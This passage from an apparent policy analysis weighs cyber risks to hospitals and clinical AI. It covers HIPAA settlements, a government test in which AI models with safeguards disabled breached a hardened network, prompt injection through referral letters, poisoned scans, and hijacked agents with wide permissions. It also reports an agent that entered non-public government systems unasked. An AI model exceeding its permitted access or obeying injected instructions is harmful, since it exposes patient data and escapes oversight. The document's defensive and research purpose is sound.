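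Smaller cases suggest enforcement is a bigger weakness than the wording of the rules. TechTarget's *OCR settles four HIPAA investigations, prioritizes risk analysis* describes an imaging company, Assured Imaging, that had never done a risk analysis meeting HIPAA's requirements when a ransomware attack affected 244,813 people in May 2020. The company settled in 2026 for $375,000, about $1.50 per person, without admitting liability. Legal 500's *OCR Settles HIPAA Security Rule Violations For $700K* (2026) describes a genetic testing company that had left former users' access open. HHS settled that case more than six years after the breach. These cases show that a hospital can neglect a basic duty for years before a regulator notices, but they don't show how common such failures are, because HHS tends to publicise cases where it found violations.

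No model-level defence would have helped Change, because the criminals had no need to fool a model. They needed one password.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the year's security news in healthcare was about attackers using AI models to break into ordinary networks. These attacks are easily confused with attacks on AI models, such as prompt injection, which call for different defences.

The clearest evidence about attacks by AI came on 1 December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra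 did so in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Real hospitals are harder to attack than Zero Energy in some ways and easier in others. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A hospital with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But many hospitals run old software, and they update it slowly because clinical systems have to stay available. Criminals can also avoid the safeguards on commercial models by downloading an open-weight model and removing its restrictions. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in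 hacking ability in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it does not predict that they will match the latest jumps in ability.

The result strengthens the case for ordinary security. In 2024, human attackers spent nine days inside a network to carry out an attack that earned $22 million. If software can do similar work for a few hundred dollars, criminals can afford to attack clinics that used to be too small to be worth the effort. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An American hospital's risk analysis could therefore look complete but no longer describe the threat.

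Hospitals had begun to organise before this. In August the Coalition for Health AI (2026), a nonprofit that produces guidance on AI in healthcare, announced a work group of nearly 100 people on the cyber risks of the most advanced models. It plans to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks by the end of the year. The coalition says it formed the group because of the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which it expects to speed up attacks and make large-scale data theft and ransomware easier. The group's work is again mainly about attacks by AI and using AI for defence. A clinic worried about instructions in a referral letter will find more help in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide.

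Defenders benefit from the same abilities. In Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google reports that its new model found a critical flaw, missed by earlier leading models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. Google did not name the product or say whether anyone had patched it, so hospitals cannot check whether they are affected. A criminal with a comparable model might find the same flaw, although Google's discovery was not itself an attack on or by AI.

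Unapproved AI tools are a different problem because most of the known incidents involve no attacker. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). In Ontario in 2024, a meeting agent joined a discussion among hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation, transcribed what they said about seven patients, and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). Bettelheim also reports that an OpenAI agent researching public data on health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network in the summer of 2026, apparently without anyone asking it to.

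Every unapproved AI agent is a target that the hospital's security staff don't know about. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT, and 28% said their organisation already had agents in routine use. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it benefits from an alarming figure. Even if the true share is half as large, many hospitals could not list the systems that an injected instruction might reach.

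### Motives, access and costs

Whether anyone will attack clinical models depends on what they would gain compared with easier crimes.

| Attacker | What an attack on a model offers | Access and cost | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with a grudge | Harm that resembles a software error | Already has access to records or scans, so the cost is low | Changing or deleting the record directly |
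| Fraudulent clinic | Payment for treatment that a patient doesn't need | Controls the images and notes it submits, and can try repeatedly | Billing for work it never did |
| Criminal gang | Patient data, if the model is an agent with wide permissions | Can send documents from outside for almost nothing | Stolen passwords and ransomware |
| State | Harm to a chosen person, or loss of trust in a health system | Can afford years of preparation and a compromised supplier | Shutting down hospital networks |

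Fraud seems the most likely motive. The dishonest clinic in Finlayson and colleagues' example earns money from each attack and can stop before anyone becomes suspicious. Fraud with text is easier still. Akinci D'Antonoli told a 2026 radiology congress that anyone "with an internet connection and a bit of curiosity" can now attempt prompt injection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*. A clinic could try different wordings in its notes until an insurer's software approved more claims. The victims would mostly be insurers, so the risk of fraud is a better reason to protect insurers' models than to harden a hospital's X-ray classifier.

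Criminal gangs have little reason to change a diagnosis, since they can't easily sell a wrong one. They could threaten to reveal that they had tampered with an unknown number of scans, but ransomware already gives them the same leverage and takes less specialised work. They have more reason to attack AI agents, because a gang that takes control of an agent with access to thousands of records can steal them without a password. Of all the attacks on clinical AI, this one fits best with what criminals already do, and giving agents narrow permissions is a good defence against it.

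Insiders and states would attack a clinical model mainly to avoid being caught. An employee who deletes a patient's allergy from the record leaves a log entry under their own name, while one who poisons a training image may never be identified. Such attacks are probably rare, because few people want to harm patients and most of those who do have simpler methods. A state that wanted to injure one prominent patient might accept the extra work because nobody would investigate the error. There is no public evidence that any state has tried this, and a hospital could not reasonably plan its budget around the possibility.

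On this evidence, most hospitals should spend their scarce money on ordinary security first: multi-factor authentication on every remote login, fast patching, backups that an intruder can't reach, and removing old accounts. Two AI-specific measures are also cheap enough to fund now. The first is to list every AI agent and limit its permissions, which protects against stolen passwords as well as injected instructions. The second is to keep the inputs and outputs of clinical AI tools long enough to investigate a strange result. Vendors should do the expensive work of testing and hardening models, because they can spread the cost over thousands of customers. If AI tools begin to change prescriptions or approve treatment without a person checking them, protecting the model will become a higher priority, because an attacker will gain more by fooling it.

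### How to find out

Better evidence on how often attackers target clinical models would not be hard to collect. HHS and the FDA could add a category for suspected manipulation of an AI system to the reports they already receive, and ask whether the incident was an attack on AI, an attack by AI or an accident. Reports should include failed attempts. Hospitals would be more willing to submit reports if they could do so confidentially and without a penalty for each one. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations already share cyberattack warnings, could collect them.

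Reporting relies on someone noticing an attack, so researchers should also search for attacks. A group of hospitals could search a random sample of incoming letters and faxes for text written to instruct a language model. If they checked 30,000 documents with a reliable method and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 contained such text. The earlier illustration of a hospital facing 100 injections a year was based on that rate, and a search of this size could show whether it is too high. The search would miss letters that contain only false facts. To find altered images, hospitals could compare a sample of archived scans with fingerprints taken at the scanner.

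Neither method shows which weakness an attacker would choose. A government or a large insurer could test this by hiring several red teams to attack a sample of consenting hospitals. Each team would get the same budget and the same goals, such as changing an invented patient's treatment plan and stealing invented records. The teams could use stolen passwords, letters containing injected instructions, altered scans or an AI agent that hunts for software flaws. The hospitals' staff would not know the dates. If most teams reached the goals through an unprotected login, hospitals would have good reason to keep spending on login security. If the teams found it cheaper to send a letter with injected instructions, defences against the attacks shown in laboratories would deserve a much larger share of the budget, even if no real victim had been confirmed.
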